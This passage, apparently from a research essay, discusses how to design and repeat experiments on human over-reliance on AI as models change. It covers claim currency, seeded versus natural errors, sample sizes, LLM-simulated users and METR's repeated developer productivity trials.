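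Researchers who study how people use AI often assume that another model could replace the one they tested. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on language models from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and 130 of them used OpenAI's closed GPT models. Many of the papers described systems that could run on a different model, and some suggested that future models would fix the weaknesses they had found. Future models may fix weaknesses in the output, but people might also check a better model's work differently.

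### Claim currency

A finding from an old model can still be right. Iacono distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", which is how well a conclusion is still supported after the systems it was drawn from have changed. Iacono also proposes four types of claim that may age at different speeds. The examples below come from studies described earlier.

| Type of claim | Example | Likely effect of a new model |
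|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | AI alone is right on 65% of safety questions | Often changes it |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | A coding agent asks before it runs a command | Changes it if the product changes too |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | An agent's errors pass the automatic checks | Varies, and the pattern may outlast the score |
| Effects on people and institutions | People check less when they have other tasks | Often changes it more slowly |

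The numbers in over-reliance studies usually depend on the AI's errors as well as on people's behavior, so these results don't belong entirely in the last row. In the "I don't know" study, people with AI advice declined to answer less often, which is an effect on people. Their accuracy also fell, but that depended on the deliberately bad advice, so it would probably not hold for a newer model that gets most of the questions right, even if people still declined less often.

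The findings from the experiment with silent coding errors should also be considered separately. The share of errors that participants fixed varied widely between tasks, so the average may not hold for an agent with a different mix of errors. Participants also often ran checks that could not have revealed the error. This finding may last longer because it concerns how people choose tests, though it could change if a new agent suggested better ones.

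Iacono has not tested whether the four types predict how long findings last, but they are still useful for deciding what to repeat. Iacono recommends choosing a small set of important cases in advance and rerunning them on later models. Asking each new model the six film questions would take almost no effort and would show when the accuracy result no longer applied. Researchers would have to recruit participants again to learn whether people still declined less often.

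### Experiments that would separate the three views

The three views of over-reliance predict different results when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| What researchers change | What they keep the same | Result to look for | View it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy | The errors used for testing and the kind of interaction | People accept more of the same errors from the more accurate AI | Better AI makes over-reliance worse |
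| How visible the errors are | Accuracy and the kind of interaction | Visibility changes acceptance, while accuracy has little effect | Findings reflect the AI of their time |
| The kind of interaction | The model, the cases and the errors | Acceptance differs more between kinds than between models | Findings belong to the kind of interaction |

One experiment should test the first two changes together. One group would check an AI that is right 80% of the time, and another group would check one that is right 98% of the time. Half of each group would see obvious errors and the other half subtle ones. Earlier experiments did only part of this. Participants in the diagram experiment did not have to catch the failures. In the recruiter experiment, the better AI was also described with stronger praise, and its errors may have been less visible.

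Such an experiment should report the number of accepted errors as well as the acceptance rate. If people accept the same errors more often when the AI is more accurate, that would be good evidence that accuracy makes people less careful. The stronger claim that people get worse results with better AI would need evidence that the accepted errors do more harm in total, or that people turn more right answers into wrong ones.

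Real updates change accuracy, visibility and writing style together, so researchers also need to repeat one protocol on successive models. They can keep the tasks, instructions and pay the same, but people change too. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), 120 students described programming tasks to OpenAI's Codex. ChatGPT came out between the pilot and the main study, and students who took part in the last month did significantly better than the others, although the model stayed the same. They may have become more familiar with AI or taken their programming course more recently. If the researchers had switched models halfway, they could have credited the new model with this improvement.

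A better design retests the old model alongside the new one and randomly assigns people to one or the other. In a hypothetical example, people accepted 40% of an older model's errors in 2024. In 2026, similar people accepted 50% of the same model's errors and 55% of a new model's. Of the 15-point increase, 10 points came from changes in people or their circumstances and 5 from the new model. Participants should not know which model they are using, because a new model's reputation could affect how carefully they check its answers.

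This design works only if the old model is still available. During the study by Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex within a week, though it later postponed this. Nguyen and colleagues recommend open models, which researchers can keep, even if these perform less well. A model can also change under the same name. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, and researchers could no longer get the earlier version. The experts suggested that developers guarantee access to unchanged versions for the length of a study.

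To test whether the kind of interaction matters, researchers could keep the model fixed and vary how clerks use it on the billing complaints described earlier. Some clerks would see a recommended refund, some would see a suggested ending to a sentence that promises the refund, and others would approve an agent's payment. All three groups would see the same recorded errors. Because "accepting" means something different in each arrangement, the best common measure is the number of wrong refunds the company pays. If the cases are delegated to the AI, no clerk reviews them, so researchers can count the AI's errors.

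Repeating this experiment with an older and a newer model would show whether the arrangement or the model matters more. One extra group should choose its own arrangement, because clerks might hand more complaints to the better model, and an experiment that assigns every arrangement would miss that part of the model's effect.

### Natural errors at natural rates

Seeding errors makes these experiments practical, but people may find seeded errors easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes, and frequent errors may keep people alert. Using the model's own errors at their natural rate avoids both problems but takes far more work, because observing n errors from an AI with error rate e requires about n/e judgments.

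With 100 errors and an acceptance rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 60%, researchers need about 385 errors from each model.

| AI error rate | Judgments for 100 errors | Judgments for 385 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 400 | 1,540 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3,850 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 38,500 |
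| 0.1% | 100,000 | 385,000 |

At one minute per judgment, 38,500 judgments take about 640 hours. The real number would be higher, because several judgments by the same person provide less information than the same number by different people. Experiments with few cases per person also waste many participants. If participants each judge 50 answers from an AI that errs 1% of the time, about 60% of them will never see an error.

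Few laboratories could collect enough judgments for this, but some employers already do. A company whose staff review 2,000 outputs a day would encounter about 100 errors in a five-day week at a 1% error rate. The hard part is identifying the errors. Unless later events such as customer complaints reveal them, experts would have to recheck a random sample of about 10,000 outputs to find 100 errors.

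An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often introduce new tools in stages, which gives researchers an easy comparison. If a company gives half its offices a new model in March and the rest in June, researchers can compare the two halves during the months between. The order should be random or based on something unrelated to the staff. If the keenest offices go first, differences in how staff check the model's output may reflect the people more than the model.

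### Simulated users and replayed prompts

One shortcut is to replace the human participants with language models. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared simulated users with 50 real people from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' study of confidence phrases, in which participants saw only the opening words of each answer. It compared 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of confidence.

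In a test that balanced the order of the two options, Mistral Small came closest of four models to the human reliance rates, but its rates still differed from them by an average of 22.5 percentage points. For example, people relied on confident answers to mathematics questions 90% of the time, while Mistral Small did so 43% of the time.

Simulated users might still be useful if they reproduced the differences between conditions. Mistral Small was off by 8.3 points on average for differences between subjects. Assuming no difference between subjects would have been off by 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would differ from the first by about 3.5 points. In another version of the test, giving one model a range of personas brought its reliance rates closer to people's but made its differences between subjects less accurate.

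Wang and Hu tested no leading commercial model, so a stronger simulator might do better. They also had only average human rates from one small study and had to guess which confidence phrase went with which question. Still, their results don't justify replacing people with these simulated users, or even using them to choose which conditions to test on people.

Even a more accurate simulator might still be wrong about new models, because researchers can check it only against how people behaved with earlier AI. The experiment is supposed to find out whether people behave differently with a new model. If they do, the simulator could miss the change despite matching all the old data.

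Replaying people's recorded requests on another model is a more limited but safer shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues ran more than 2,000 prompts that students had written for Codex on the open model StarCoder to measure how reliably each produced working code. The same method could show how a new model's errors differ from an old one's on real requests, but not whether people would accept those errors. It also becomes less realistic after the first request, because students rewrote their prompts in response to the code they got back.

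### METR's repeated trial

Vaccaro and colleagues' self-updating meta-analysis includes newer AI by pooling different experiments, but researchers seldom repeat the same experiment. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to repeat one with programmers. Its trials measured how long tasks took, not how many errors people accepted, but they show how hard it is to repeat a study after AI and its users have changed.

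*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that METR began in August 2025, with newer tools, to a trial that ran from February to June 2025. In the original trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

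| | Early 2025 | Follow-up, returning programmers | Follow-up, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Neither follow-up result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. But if the intervals are the usual 95% ones and the two estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the one among returning programmers only about 2% of the time. AI probably did become more helpful, though not necessarily because the models improved. Programmers had also started using agents more and had more experience with AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

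The follow-up probably understates how much AI helped. More programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. In the original trial, too, one programmer avoided submitting important or daunting tasks (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*). METR (2026) calls the new data very weak evidence for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, puts METR's overall speed-up at 6%, but gets about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect.

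Research on over-reliance could run into the same difficulty. An experiment usually needs participants to do some work without AI to show that they could have done better than the AI. The people who depend on AI most may be the least willing to do this, so a study could lose the participants most likely to over-rely. Asking someone to do a day's programming without an agent demands much more than asking for a quick first answer before showing AI advice.

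Asking people about their own work avoids this problem, but their answers may be inaccurate. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these figures are too high, and its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it studied. Surveys are even less suitable for measuring over-reliance, because people can't report errors they never noticed.

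METR has since tried a design in which everyone has AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

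Researchers could use the same design to compare how many errors people accept from each model. They would need a task whose errors experts can find and count in the finished work, which is harder than timing a script. They would also need to record which errors participants noticed and corrected while working, since a low final count could come from a better model or from more careful people. They would still need a small unaided group to show which of the remaining errors people would have avoided on their own.
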